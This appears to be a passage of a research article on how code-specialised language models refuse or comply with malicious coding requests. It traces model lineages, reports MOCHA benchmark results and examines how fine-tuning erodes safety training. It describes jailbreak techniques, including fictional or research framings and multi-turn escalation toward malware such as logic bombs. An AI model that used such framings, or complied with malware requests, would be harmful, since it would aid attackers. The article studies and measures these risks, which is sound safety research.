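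Deatc also tested whether giving a model a code skeleton to complete made it more compliant. The test covered only Dolphin-Mixtral and prompts that had not already produced a plainly harmful answer. With the skeleton, 24% of the cyberattack prompts produced one, and the share of harmless answers fell from 36% to 16%. The fall in harmless answers is more informative, because the selection of prompts meant that the harmful share started at zero and could only rise. It suggests that tests using only chat-style requests may miss some of what a code model will do when someone asks it to finish a file.

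A larger study from the same group did not find that code models as a class behave differently. In *Code Red!*, Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues (2025) tested 70 models on 509 prompts, this time including malware. They labelled 1,000 answers by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. When they ranked the models from fewest to most harmful answers, DeepSeek-Coder came 20th, a code-chat version of Google's PaLM 2 came 49th, and Mistral's Codestral Mamba came 62nd. Three models are too few to prove much, and the ranking includes no StarCoder or WizardCoder model. But if training on code were the main cause of compliance, the three would probably rank closer together.

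### Could ChatGPT's answers have taught WizardCoder to refuse?

One could reasonably object to calling WizardCoder a model without safety training, because its training answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had trained to refuse harmful requests. If some of the tasks looked harmful, GPT-3.5 Turbo may have refused them, and those refusals could have ended up in the training data. WizardCoder would then have learned to refuse from them, much as Code Llama - Instruct did from Llama 2-Chat's data, though in WizardCoder's case this would have been unintentional.

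This could have happened, but the training set probably contained few refusals. The seed tasks were coding exercises, and the rewriting made them harder but not more sensitive. GPT-3.5 also did not refuse consistently. Its five versions in Al-Kaswan and colleagues' ranking placed between 26th and 54th of 70, though the version that generated WizardCoder's training data may not be among them. If one answer in a thousand had been a refusal, the training set would have contained about 78 of them. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, a similar number of examples was enough to damage refusals, but teaching a behaviour may take more examples than disrupting one.

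The "CodeLlama" in Deatc's results may have acquired its refusals this way. It is a fine-tune by Phind, a company that made a search engine for programmers, not a Meta release. Deatc treats it as an aligned model, and it gave harmless answers to 54% of the prompts. Phind's announcement calls it "a fine-tuned CodeLlama-34B", which suggests that the parent was the plain base model. If so, the harmless answers can't have come from safety training in the parent's weights. Phind's fine-tuning data is the obvious candidate, although the hosting service might also have added instructions to the prompt. If Phind started from Code Llama - Instruct instead, inheritance through the weights could explain the result.

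For WizardCoder, the simplest check is to search the training answers for refusals and read them, since some, such as "I can't access your database", have nothing to do with safety. The location of a refusal also matters because, if GPT-3.5 Turbo declined to rewrite a task, its refusal might have been saved as the next task. The model would then have learned to respond to a refusal rather than produce one.

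Finding safety refusals in the answers would show that WizardCoder could have learned from them. To find out whether it did, someone would have to fine-tune StarCoder twice, once on all the examples and once with the refusals removed, and compare their refusal rates under the same conditions:

T = R(all examples) − R(refusals removed)

If T is clearly above zero, the teacher's refusals had an effect. If it is close to zero, any refusals from WizardCoder need another explanation. Comparing only WizardCoder with StarCoder would not show whether the teacher's refusals had an effect, because fine-tuning also changes how a model responds to requests in general.

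Luo and colleagues have already run part of a weaker test. They fine-tuned StarCoder separately on tasks that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Code Llama - Instruct 34B had made harder. For the Code Llama tasks, the answers came from a copy of Code Llama - Instruct that they had further tuned on Code Alpaca. The resulting models solved 62.2%, 59.8% and 55.5% of HumanEval problems, respectively. If refusals pass from teacher to student, the three models might also differ in how often they refuse and how they word it. The paper reports only the coding scores, and comparing refusals across these models could not replace the direct comparison because the tasks differed along with the teachers.

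## DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen-Coder and other families with their own post-training

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google turned their own code models into assistants, while BigCode left most of that work to other teams. If one of these assistants refuses a malware request, its developer probably taught it to during post-training, deliberately or not. When the developers name a model's exact parent, it is a base model or a checkpoint from partway through pretraining. A low refusal rate in these families is therefore more likely to reflect light safety training than the loss of earlier safety training. However, their technical reports contain very little about safety data, and some of the models refuse far more often than the published recipes suggest.

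### DeepSeek's three starting points

DeepSeek trained its first code models from scratch, so the base models don't derive from an earlier model. *DeepSeek-Coder* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes models with 1.3, 6.7 and 33 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained each on 2 trillion tokens, 87% of them source code. The models share an architecture with DeepSeek LLM, the company's general language model, but not its weights.

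DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base models on 2 billion tokens of instruction data to make DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct. Guo and colleagues describe this data as "helpful and impartial human instructions" and give its format, but they don't mention safety or refusals. Their sample conversations cover a snake game, a student database and a programming puzzle. "Impartial" may mean that someone screened the data for bias, but such screening would have little to do with whether the model refuses to write malware.

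Despite its name, DeepSeek-Coder-v1.5 started from DeepSeek-LLM-7B Base rather than from an earlier DeepSeek-Coder model. Its parent was therefore a base model, which DeepSeek continued pretraining on a mixture that was 70% source code. Guo and colleagues give the amount as 2 trillion tokens in one place and 2 billion in another. Two trillion is much more plausible, since v1.5 nearly matches the coding scores of the 6.7B model that DeepSeek trained from scratch on 2 trillion tokens.

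The next version, *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), started from a checkpoint of DeepSeek-V2, a newer general model. DeepSeek saved this checkpoint after 4.2 trillion tokens, before pretraining was complete, and then trained it on another 6 trillion. Because post-training normally follows pretraining, the checkpoint almost certainly predates any safety training that DeepSeek-V2's chat version received.

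DeepSeek-Coder-V2 could still have learned refusals from its instruction data. Zhu and colleagues combined 20,000 coding examples and 30,000 mathematics examples with an unspecified amount of DeepSeek-V2's general instruction data. If the general data included refusals, the code model inherited them through data, much as Code Llama - Instruct did from Llama 2-Chat.

The reinforcement learning that followed probably didn't teach the model to refuse requests. It used about 40,000 coding and mathematics prompts, and every coding prompt came with test cases. Some had too few tests to catch every wrong answer, so the team trained a reward model on the compiler's feedback and used its scores instead. A refusal passes no tests, so a reward model trained this way would probably give it a low score.

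### Qwen2.5-Coder's published recipe

Alibaba's Qwen team built Qwen2.5-Coder in six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the models as "derived from the Qwen2.5 LLMs" and reports that continued pretraining used more than 5.5 trillion tokens. It doesn't name the starting checkpoint, and Qwen2.5 has both base and instruction-tuned versions. The base version is the more likely starting point, because developers rarely run trillions of tokens of next-token training on a finished chat model.

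The team's post-training had three steps:

1. Fine-tune the base model on tens of millions of varied but low-quality instruction examples.
2. Fine-tune it again on millions of better ones. For these, a language model wrote several answers to the same request and another model's scores decided which to keep.
3. Apply DPO, with preferences that came from running the code or, where tests were impractical, from a language model's judgement.

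Hui and colleagues mention no safety data at any of these steps, and their filters would have removed many refusals. The team used a classifier to label each example by programming language and discarded most examples without code, because too many of them hurt the model's coding. A refusal to write a keylogger usually contains no code. The team also scored examples on a checklist that included the presence of code, its correctness and whether it had useful comments. A model trained only this way should seldom refuse anything.

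### CodeGemma and Gemma's fine-tuning data

*CodeGemma* (2024) states that Google's CodeGemma team started from the pretrained versions of Gemma, the company's family of open general models, and trained them on another 500 billion to 1 trillion tokens, mostly code. The team released a 2B model for code completion, a 7B base model and a 7B instruction-tuned model. Only the instruction-tuned model received post-training, in the form of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

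CodeGemma's instruction data combined public mathematics problems, synthetic coding examples and "the finetuning datasets used by Gemma". *CodeGemma* does not discuss refusals separately, but the Gemma datasets probably included some. In *Gemma* (2024), Google cites extensive safety evaluations and mitigations for the general models and reports that those models beat competitors on six safety benchmarks.

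The instruction-tuned Gemma model is related to CodeGemma but is not its parent. Like Code Llama - Instruct, CodeGemma's instruction-tuned model therefore probably inherited refusals through data rather than weights. This would help explain why CodeGemma gave the most harmless answers in Deatc's tests at Delft.

### Newer releases

Qwen3-Coder-Next is an 80-billion-parameter model for coding agents, which write code, run it and respond to the results. Alibaba's Qwen team disclosed more about its origins than Hui and colleagues did for Qwen2.5-Coder. According to *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the team trained the pretrained base version of Qwen3-Next on trillions more tokens, mostly natural text and code. The team then used supervised fine-tuning, partly on in-house data "with a focus on alignment quality and safety behaviors". It therefore deliberately added at least some of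 the model's refusals.

The team did not describe the safety examples or say how many there were. To check quality, an agent acted as a user, tried to run the code or commands in each response, and judged whether the response advanced the task. A refusal doesn't advance a malicious task, so the team presumably exempted safety examples from this check. Otherwise, the check may have discarded the refusals the team wanted to teach.

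After fine-tuning, the team trained separate expert models for areas such as software engineering and web development, then distilled their abilities into a single model. None of these areas is safety, so the final model would keep its refusals only if they persisted through both the expert training and the distillation.

Qwen3-Coder-Next could also have picked up refusals before fine-tuning. Its continued pretraining data included question-and-answer pairs and records of agents performing tasks, both generated by the earlier Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B-Instruct. If that model refused any tasks, a few refusals may have ended up in the data, although the team removed agent records that ended in failure. The base version released alongside the finished model was therefore trained on an instruction-tuned model's answers, much as Olmo 3 Base was trained on instruction data in midtraining.

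The origins of Mistral's code models are less clear. Zhu and colleagues describe Codestral as a 22B model trained on more than 80 programming languages, which could mean it was trained from scratch or started from an existing Mistral checkpoint. Devstral, Mistral's later model for coding agents, is usually described as built on Mistral Small 3.1. That name covers both a base model and an instruction-tuned one, so, as with "based on Llama 2", it doesn't establish whether the parent was aligned.

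OpenAI has used the name Codex for models with different histories. Guo and colleagues tested code-cushman-001, a 12B model from the original Codex line, which predates ChatGPT. It was the first model behind the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot. In 2025, OpenAI introduced codex-1 as a version of its reasoning model o3 optimised for software engineering. If training started from the finished o3, codex-1 began as an aligned model, and further training could have eroded its safety training. If it branched off earlier, the two are closer to separate models developed from a common base.

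The table covers the models for which the developers' own reports give at least part of the history.

| Model | Pretraining started from | Post-training | Safety data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct | scratch | supervised fine-tuning | not disclosed |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct-v1.5 | DeepSeek-LLM-7B Base | instruction tuning, details not disclosed | not disclosed |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | unfinished DeepSeek-V2 | supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | not disclosed |
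| Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct | Qwen2.5, exact checkpoint not disclosed | two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, DPO | not disclosed |
| CodeGemma 7B, instruction-tuned | Gemma 7B base | supervised fine-tuning, RLHF | probably, within Gemma's data |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Qwen3-Next base | supervised fine-tuning, expert models, distillation | yes |

A model whose report doesn't mention safety training may still have had some, because developers write these reports mainly to explain and advertise coding ability and may leave out a small safety dataset. The model's behaviour is therefore useful evidence of whether it had any.

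### How MOCHA tests refusals

Wahed, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *MOCHA*, tested several of these families on malicious coding requests. Their benchmark contains more than 10,000 prompts in 13 categories, including keyloggers, ransomware and backdoors. The team, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, built it in three stages:

1. They collected 387 short phrases describing malicious aims, such as "time-sensitive logic bombs", and had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, turn them into 1,821 plain requests.
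2. The model then disguised these requests using 17 known jailbreak strategies, such as a fictional workshop or a claim to be doing research. This produced 5,430 single-turn jailbreaks.
3. Finally, it split malicious tasks into as many as five steps that become more suspicious as the conversation goes on, which gave 3,601 multi-turn attacks.

Most of the prompts are for training models to refuse. The tests use 400, half drawn at random from all the categories and half about logic bombs, programs that do damage when some condition is met. Wahed and colleagues kept logic bombs out of the training data to check whether models learned to refuse an unfamiliar kind of attack.

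To score a conversation, they first searched it for common refusal phrases, which counted as a failed attack, and for code, which counted as a successful one. GPT-4o judged the remaining conversations and treated even partial or hypothetical help as a success for the attacker. They didn't run the code, so a model that answered a malicious request with a harmless placeholder program would count as complying.

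The next table gives the percentage of each kind of prompt that each model refused. The code models are all instruction-tuned, although Wahed and colleagues label some of them "Base", meaning not yet fine-tuned on MOCHA. The last four rows are general models, for comparison.

| Model | Plain requests | Single-turn jailbreaks | Multi-turn attacks | All 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 5.5 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
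| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 44.0 | 13.8 | 0.0 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 18.7 | 10.2 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 39.6 | 12.0 | 1.4 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 81.3 | 30.5 | 2.1 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 76.9 | 36.5 | 4.9 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 87.9 | 57.5 | 14.1 | 49.0 |
| Codestral 25.01 | 14.3 | 4.2 | 0.0 | 5.0 |
| Mistral Large | 19.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 54.9 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 20.5 |
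| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.8 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 29.9 | 4.2 | 33.3 |

Responses to the plain requests best show whether a model learned to refuse malware at all. The overall figures depend heavily on how many jailbreaks the test contains, and even a well-trained model can comply with a jailbreak. Judging from the percentages, only 91 of the 400 prompts were plain requests, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. Qwen2.5-Coder 3B refused 74 of the 91, and the 7B model refused 70.

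Qwen2.5-Coder 14B refused slightly more of the plain requests than GPT-4o. Its published training recipe doesn't readily explain this, since it mentions no safety data and discards most examples without code. Hui and colleagues included some undescribed "common data" in the DPO stage, which could have contained refusals. They may also have added safety examples after filtering without reporting them. It is less likely that the refusals were accidentally copied from the language models that wrote the training answers, since the filters should have caught many of them.

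DeepSeek-Coder also seems to have learned some refusals. Wahed and colleagues tested the 1.3B model on the coding prompts from AdvBench, an older set of bluntly harmful requests, and it refused 94.4% of them. It refused only 9.4% of the prompts in RMCBench, a larger collection of malicious-code requests. Such a large difference would be unlikely if the model refused at random or simply failed to write code. The model may have learned to refuse a narrow range of obvious phrasings, or the test software may have added a default system prompt that affected some requests more than others. AdvBench has only 36 coding prompts, and every model with an AdvBench result in their paper refused at least 94% of them, so these results can't be used to rank the families.

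### Size within a family

Models in the same family usually share a training recipe, so they differ in fewer ways than models from different developers. In Qwen2.5-Coder, the refusal rate for plain requests rises from 18.7% at 0.5B to 87.9% at 14B. All sizes had the same 5.5 trillion tokens of continued pretraining, so the amount of code training can't explain this 69-point difference. In DeepSeek-Coder, where both tested sizes were trained on 2 trillion tokens, the rate rises from 5.5% at 1.3B to 44.0% at 6.7B.

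As with Code Llama, the larger models may have learned a more general rule. The multi-turn results support this for Qwen, whose 0.5B model refused none of the attacks while its 14B model refused 14.1%. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B also refused none, which suggests its refusal training was narrower as well as lighter, though Qwen2.5-Coder 7B refused only 4.9%.

The rise may not continue beyond 14B. Wahed and colleagues did not test the 32B model, and it refused less than the 7B model on MalwareBench. The developers may also have varied the post-training between sizes without reporting it.

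A fair comparison between families should therefore use models of similar size. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B refused 76.9% of plain requests, and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B refused 44.0%. DeepSeek's company-wide average would look worse than Qwen's partly because it includes a 1.3B model and nothing larger than 6.7B.

### Weak post-training or erosion?

A low refusal rate could mean that the developer taught refusals poorly, or that the model learned them well and then lost them. Code specialisation could have caused that loss only if the model was built from an aligned parent, and most of these models were not. DeepSeek-Coder was trained from scratch, and the known parents of its successors, of CodeGemma and of Qwen3-Coder-Next had not been through safety training.

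The general models in MOCHA also give reason not to treat a low refusal rate as a sign of specialisation. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused fewer plain requests than DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused fewer than Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. Codestral's rate was 14.3%, compared with 19.8% for Mistral Large, Mistral's own general chat model, a difference of five prompts out of 91. Mistral Large isn't known to be Codestral's parent, so the difference doesn't measure how much safety training Codestral lost, but the two low rates suggest that Mistral trained both models only lightly to refuse malware.

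Qwen2.5-Coder is the only family in the table whose parent could in principle have been aligned, because Hui and colleagues don't name the checkpoint. Even if it was aligned, the larger models still refuse most plain requests, so their refusal rate on those requests can't have fallen far. The 14B model refuses 87.9% of them, so its rate can have fallen by at most 12.1 points. The 0.5B model's rate could have fallen much further, but its low rate could just as easily be a result of its size.

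Erosion could still occur within a lab's own post-training. Suppose that DeepSeek-V2's instruction data taught DeepSeek-Coder-V2 to refuse during supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned checkpoint would then be an aligned parent, and reinforcement learning on coding problems might weaken its refusals:

E = R(after supervised fine-tuning) − R(after reinforcement learning)

This is plausible, given the damage that harmless fine-tuning did in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Training and combining the expert models for Qwen3-Coder-Next carries a similar risk. But researchers would need the checkpoint from between the two stages to measure E. Comparing the released base model with the finished assistant gives only the net effect of all post-training, so it could miss a late loss that was offset by an earlier gain.

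If a system prompt telling a model to reject requests that appear malicious has little effect, that is poor evidence that the model never had safety training. When Wahed and colleagues added such a prompt, overall refusals rose from 14.3% to 28.5% in Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B but only from 15.8% to 16.3% in DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. They suggest that these prompts work better on models that already have some alignment. But Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which Meta had trained for safety, refused less often with the prompt (18.3%) than without it (22.8%).

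Developers sometimes leave safety training weak on purpose. Wahed and colleagues were on the winning defence team in the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a university contest on the safety of coding assistants. Amazon reportedly supplied the contest with an 8B coding model that it had built to be weakly aligned, presumably so that the defending teams would have to add most of the protection themselves. If that model complied with a malware request before a team had modified it, this would not show that its safety training had eroded.

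MOCHA also shows that a developer can raise refusal rates afterwards with more fine-tuning. It fine-tuned nine models on about 10,000 of its own prompts mixed with 10,000 ordinary coding tasks, using LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's overall refusal rate rose from 15.8% to 41.3%, while its average score on two coding benchmarks fell only from 69.3% to 68.8%. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B's refusal rate rose from 49.0% to 79.8%. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B's refusal rate on logic bombs rose from 9.0% to 30.5% even though the training data excluded them, so the effect extended beyond the kinds of programs in that data.

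These gains show that the models could still learn to refuse after code training. They don't explain why the starting rates were low, because Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an aligned chat model, improved by a similar amount, from 20.5% to 51.0%. The coding benchmarks contain ordinary programming problems, not harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a model could start to refuse legitimate security work, which Code Llama - Instruct 70B often refused, and keep nearly the same coding score.

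## Code fine-tunes that do start from an aligned model

Hobbyists, companies and university groups make many code models by downloading a finished assistant and tuning it on programming problems. If the assistant had learned to refuse harmful requests, "erosion" can be the right word for a loss of that behavior. Controlled experiments show that tuning on harmless data can cause this loss, although the clearest experiments used general instructions, not code. Han and Takahashi's audit of public fine-tunes includes code models, but not all of them had an aligned parent.

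### How harmless examples weaken refusals

Qi and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2023 with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* According to *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025), Qi's team found that about 100 harmful examples could break a model's safety training, and that even Alpaca, an ordinary public set of instructions and answers, could weaken it.

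*When Safety Routing Breaks* argues that an aligned model represents a request as harmful in its earlier layers and turns this representation into a refusal in its last layers. Fine-tuning disrupts the step that produces the refusal and leaves much of the rest intact.

To test this, the researchers worked out which words the model would favour at the start of its answer if it stopped after each layer in turn. They then calculated a margin:

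m = (highest score of any refusal word) − (highest score of any compliance word)

A positive m means the model leans towards refusing. In the aligned model, m becomes positive near the output. After tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rises through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rises earlier and further, so m stays below zero. The researchers also copied internal activations between the untuned and tuned models and found that the final layer had the most influence on whether the model refused.

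They also measured how strongly small weight changes affect the probability of a given answer. In one part of the final layer, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold for refusals after tuning, but only 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. Accuracy on the science questions fell by about 10%, while compliance with harmful requests rose from almost nothing to as much as 85.7%. A developer who checks only coding scores after fine-tuning could easily miss such a rise in compliance.

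If fine-tuning overrides refusals without erasing them, refusals should be easy to restore. Starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal phrase cut attack success by 50% without changing any weights, and training on a few safety examples also restored refusals.

Coding data probably pushes a model the same way. Nearly every answer in a set of programming exercises starts by doing the task, so training on these answers makes the model more likely to start by complying. Many hobbyists use LoRA. In these experiments, LoRA reduced the early damage, but its protection weakened as the tuning data grew.

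### The same tuning data on two different parents

Hsiung and colleagues ran an experiment that separates losing safety training from never having had it. They trained two versions of the Llama 2 7B base model to follow instructions using 52,000 conversations. One version received no safety data, while the other was also trained on Llama 2-Chat's answers to 7,774 harmful prompts. The team then fine-tuned both versions on the same four datasets. The table shows their harmfulness scores, in percent.

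| Fine-tuning data | No safety training | With safety training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 63.33 | 3.33 | 60.00 |
| Alpaca, 52,000 general instructions | 55.33 | 32.33 | 23.00 |
| SAMSum, 16,000 chats with summaries | 55.67 | 29.67 | 26.00 |
| 100 harmless requests for lists | 79.00 | 69.67 | 9.33 |
| 100 harmful requests with harmful answers | 75.33 | 64.00 | 11.33 |

Fine-tuning on Alpaca made the model with safety training 29 points more harmful and the other model 8 points less harmful. The model with safety training is still the safer of the two, so a researcher who saw only the finished models would wrongly conclude that the other one had lost safety.

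The gap between the two versions measures how much of the inherited safety survived. It fell from 60 points to 23 after fine-tuning on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, so a little over a third of the protection remained. A model can therefore inherit safety through its weights, but developers can't count on all of it surviving further fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on 100 harmless requests for lists, all taken from Alpaca, damaged safety more than fine-tuning on the whole of Alpaca. The requests came from a cluster of examples that the model represents in very similar ways, and Hsiung and colleagues think that a model overfits to such uniform data. None of their four datasets is a coding set. Programming exercises also resemble one another, so a coding set might behave like the lists, but it might equally behave like SAMSum, which is large, narrow and harmless. Other researchers have fine-tuned models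 on code under controlled conditions, but their aim was to test ways of restoring safety, such as RESTA.

The amount of safety training also mattered. With only 1,000 randomly chosen safety examples, the model started at 21.67% and rose to 56.33% after fine-tuning on Alpaca, about the same as the model with no safety training. If a code lab adds only light safety training, as DeepSeek may have done, a fine-tune of its model could resemble a fine-tune of a base model.

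Adding safety data during fine-tuning helped both versions. With safety examples equal to 3% of Alpaca, or about 1,560, the model without earlier safety training scored 31.67%, almost the same as the model that had earlier safety training but received no safety data during fine-tuning (32.33%). A finished model's score therefore can't be used to tell whether it learned its safe behaviour during fine-tuning or retained some of its parent's.

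Hsiung and colleagues' main claim is that safety training survives better when it looks less like the later tuning data. With 5,000 safety examples chosen to resemble Alpaca, the score after tuning was 44.67%, compared with 39.67% for 5,000 chosen to differ from it (lower is safer). The pattern was less clear with 1,000 examples, where a random selection did worst. If the claim holds for code, one easily tested guess is that refusals of malware requests might be lost first, since a request for a keylogger looks more like a programming exercise than a request for drug advice does.

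### An audit of public fine-tunes

Han and Takahashi tested fine-tunes that other people had published, whose makers had not chosen their data to help or harm safety research. They used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts in total, and set aside about 40% of the prompts for scoring. The benchmarks cover four areas:

- Safety has five tests, which include direct harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection.
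- Cyber misuse also has five, which include requests for help with attacks and the execution of risky code.
- Three tests of false refusals use harmless prompts that sound suspicious.
- General ability has two tests of knowledge and reasoning.

Scores run from 0 to 100 (higher is better), and every test counts equally within its area. Four of the models specialise in code. The table shows how far each scored below the instruct model in its family, so a negative number means the fine-tune did better.

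| Code model | Instruct model used for comparison | Safety | Cyber misuse | False refusals | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| code-instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 3.05 | 2.13 | −12.59 | 12.37 |
| Sushi-Coder | Qwen3-1.7B | 13.45 | 15.76 | 9.01 | 16.86 |
| LeetCoder | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13.27 | 14.93 | −9.23 | 12.86 |
| CodeForged | Qwen3.5-27B | 4.12 | −2.92 | 2.24 | 20.89 |

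General ability fell most consistently, with all four scoring at least 12 points lower. Safety results vary much more. Some of the safety tests have only about 100 scored prompts, so the difference between two models could be off by about two points by chance alone. The 3.05-point difference for code-instruct could therefore be mostly noise, but the 13-point differences are too large for that.

Every model's system prompt included an instruction to refuse unsafe requests, so the scores reflect both refusals learned in training and obedience to that instruction. They could understate the erosion of safety training if a fine-tune had lost its own refusals but still followed the prompt, or overstate it if a fine-tune complied with more unsafe requests because it had become worse at following long instructions.

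The prompt, or the way the judges applied the scoring rules, also seems to have produced a lot of caution. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored only 27.4 on false refusals, which means the judges marked it as refusing almost three quarters of the harmless prompts. The model would probably behave very differently without that system prompt. Han and Takahashi say their results do not estimate how each model behaves with its own template.

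### Which of the four code models lost refusals?

LeetCoder is the most likely case of code fine-tuning eroding a model's safety training. Its maker, justindal, used LoRA to tune an 8B Llama 3.1 model on Python solutions to problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming interviews. At the layer that Han and Takahashi measured, its weights differ from those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by only 0.2%. A model tuned from the base model would almost certainly differ by much more, so LeetCoder was very probably tuned from the Instruct model, which Meta had trained for safety.

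LeetCoder's scores are also consistent with erosion of its safety training. It scores about 51 on safety, against 64.6 for Instruct, and about 60 on cyber, against 74.9. Its acceptance rate on harmless prompts is 9 points higher. A model that had simply become more likely to answer any prompt would show both the lower scores and the higher acceptance rate.

But Han and Takahashi print the openings of two LeetCoder answers that the judges marked as compliance with harmful requests, and both begin with a refusal. One declines to encourage drug use and then turns to substance misuse among young people. The other starts "I cannot provide advice on how to improve" and then rambles. The full answers may have gone on to help, and Han and Takahashi list such mismatches among the study's limitations. Tuning on LeetCode solutions may also have made the model's prose less coherent, leading the judges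 to count some muddled refusals as help. Two answers are too few to show how common this was. Until someone reads more of them, it is better to treat the 13 points as a likely loss of uncertain size.

Sushi-Coder's starting model is less clear. Featherless AI's *Qwen3-1.7B-Sushi-Coder* describes a LoRA fine-tune on data that includes 1,408 examples from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and reasoning examples attributed to Claude. It says the model builds on "the Qwen3-1.7B base architecture", which could mean either Qwen3-1.7B, which Alibaba had post-trained, or Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which it had not. The name slightly suggests the post-trained model. If Sushi-Coder was instead fine-tuned from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the 13.45-point difference compares it with another model trained from the same base, not with the model it started from.

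The scores are also odd if fine-tuning simply made the model refuse less. Sushi-Coder complied with more harmful requests than Qwen3-1.7B, but its refusal rate on harmless ones was also 9 points higher. It seems to have become worse at telling the two apart, or its answers became harder for the judges to classify. Calling this a loss of safety is still reasonable if Qwen3-1.7B is its parent.

CodeForged's results show that the scoring can be badly wrong. Its maker removed part of Qwen3.5-27B before retraining it on code, so any damage could come from the removal rather than the retraining. When asked to write a message encouraging a teenager to take drugs, CodeForged produced a long string of punctuation marks and numbers, which the judges counted as a successful attack.

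The fourth model, *llama-3.2-1b-code-instruct*, was tuned from the base model Llama-3.2-1B, so it had no safety training to lose. Its maker trained it on half of Code Alpaca, the set of exercises that WizardCoder's training data was built from, in about five hours on one graphics card. Some of its answers still look like a base model's. Given the same request about drugs, it began a story about a teenage boy struggling with addiction. When asked for the birthday of the cartoon character Pikachu, it and the base model both gave 1 July, while Instruct gave a different date.

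The judges had trouble with answers like these because most of the scoring rules allowed only two labels, refusal or compliance, and a story, a string of symbols or a change of subject is neither. In seven of the ten safety and cyber tests, the judges also saw only the answer, not the request. Han and Takahashi had another AI model check a sample of the labels. It agreed with the judges on 79.2% of answers in one safety test but on only 52.5% in one cyber test, barely better than chance. The cyber differences are therefore less reliable than the safety ones.

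Han and Takahashi's safety patch did little for any of the four models. It raised the average score across all four areas by 0.1 points for both LeetCoder and Sushi-Coder and lowered it for the other two, but a loss in another area could have cancelled out a gain in safety.

### Recalculating the average loss

Three of the eight models in Han and Takahashi's Llama-3.2-1B averages had no aligned parent. They deliberately included one of these, the base model, to see whether their patch would work on it. That is a sensible reason to test the base model, but it doesn't justify counting the model's lack of safety training as damage from fine-tuning.

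The base model affects the cyber average most because it scores 34.54 points below Instruct on cyber. If the base model is excluded, the average cyber loss almost disappears, and the average safety loss falls from 4.9 points to 3.1.

Aegis-SFT-DPO should be excluded as well, because its training instructions, *llama 3.2 safe finetuning*, also start from the base model. Although its purpose is content safety, it received very little safety training and is, unsurprisingly, only slightly safer than its parent. In the first stage, ahczhg trained it on 400 examples twice, in groups of eight, for a total of 100 updates. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was set to rise gradually over those 100 updates, so it reached its full value only as the stage ended. The second stage used 100 examples once, with a learning rate 20 times lower.

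Removing code-instruct leaves five models, all probably descended from Instruct. The table shows the average differences at each step, where a negative number means the fine-tunes did better than Instruct.

| Models included | Safety | Cyber misuse | False refusals | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 4.9 | 4.8 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
| Without the base model | 3.1 | 0.6 | −2.4 | 9.0 |
| Without Aegis as well | 1.3 | −4.3 | −3.0 | 8.4 |
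| Without code-instruct as well | 0.9 | −5.6 | −1.0 | 7.6 |

The average loss across the four areas falls from 4.2 points to 0.5. Only the loss in general ability remains, and that is weak evidence for a model this small. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 16.9 out of 100 on general ability, even though one of the two tests is four-option multiple choice, where guessing should give about 25.

Another way to correct the error is to keep all seven real fine-tunes and compare each with its own parent, which is the base model for Aegis and code-instruct and Instruct for the other five. On average, the seven are 1.9 points safer than their parents and 9.3 points better on cyber misuse. Much of the cyber misuse gain comes from code-instruct, which is 32.4 points better than its parent. That improvement probably has little to do with values. A system prompt has little effect on a base model, and training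 on 10,000 instruction-following exercises may have taught code-instruct to follow the prompt's instructions to refuse.

None of this shows that fine-tuning Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct is safe. The five remaining models include one built to remove refusals, two to call software functions and one to assess cyber threats, so their average doesn't represent any particular kind of tuning. None of them is a coding assistant, so without code-instruct the 1B Llama results contain no evidence about how fine-tuning on code affects an aligned parent model.

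One of the four 8B Llama fine-tunes, hh_harmful, may also have started from the base model instead of Instruct. Its name doesn't include "Instruct", and its weights differ from the Instruct model's by 5.5%, while the other three differ by at most 0.3%. Updating all the weights, as its maker did, can move them further than LoRA does, but the same maker moved Qwen3-1.7B's weights by only 0.2% with the same data and method. The four fine-tunes average 8.4 points worse than Instruct on cyber misuse, and hh_harmful is 22.4 points worse. Excluding it would cut the average loss to 3.7 points but would not change LeetCoder's own difference.

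### Coding agents built on finished assistants

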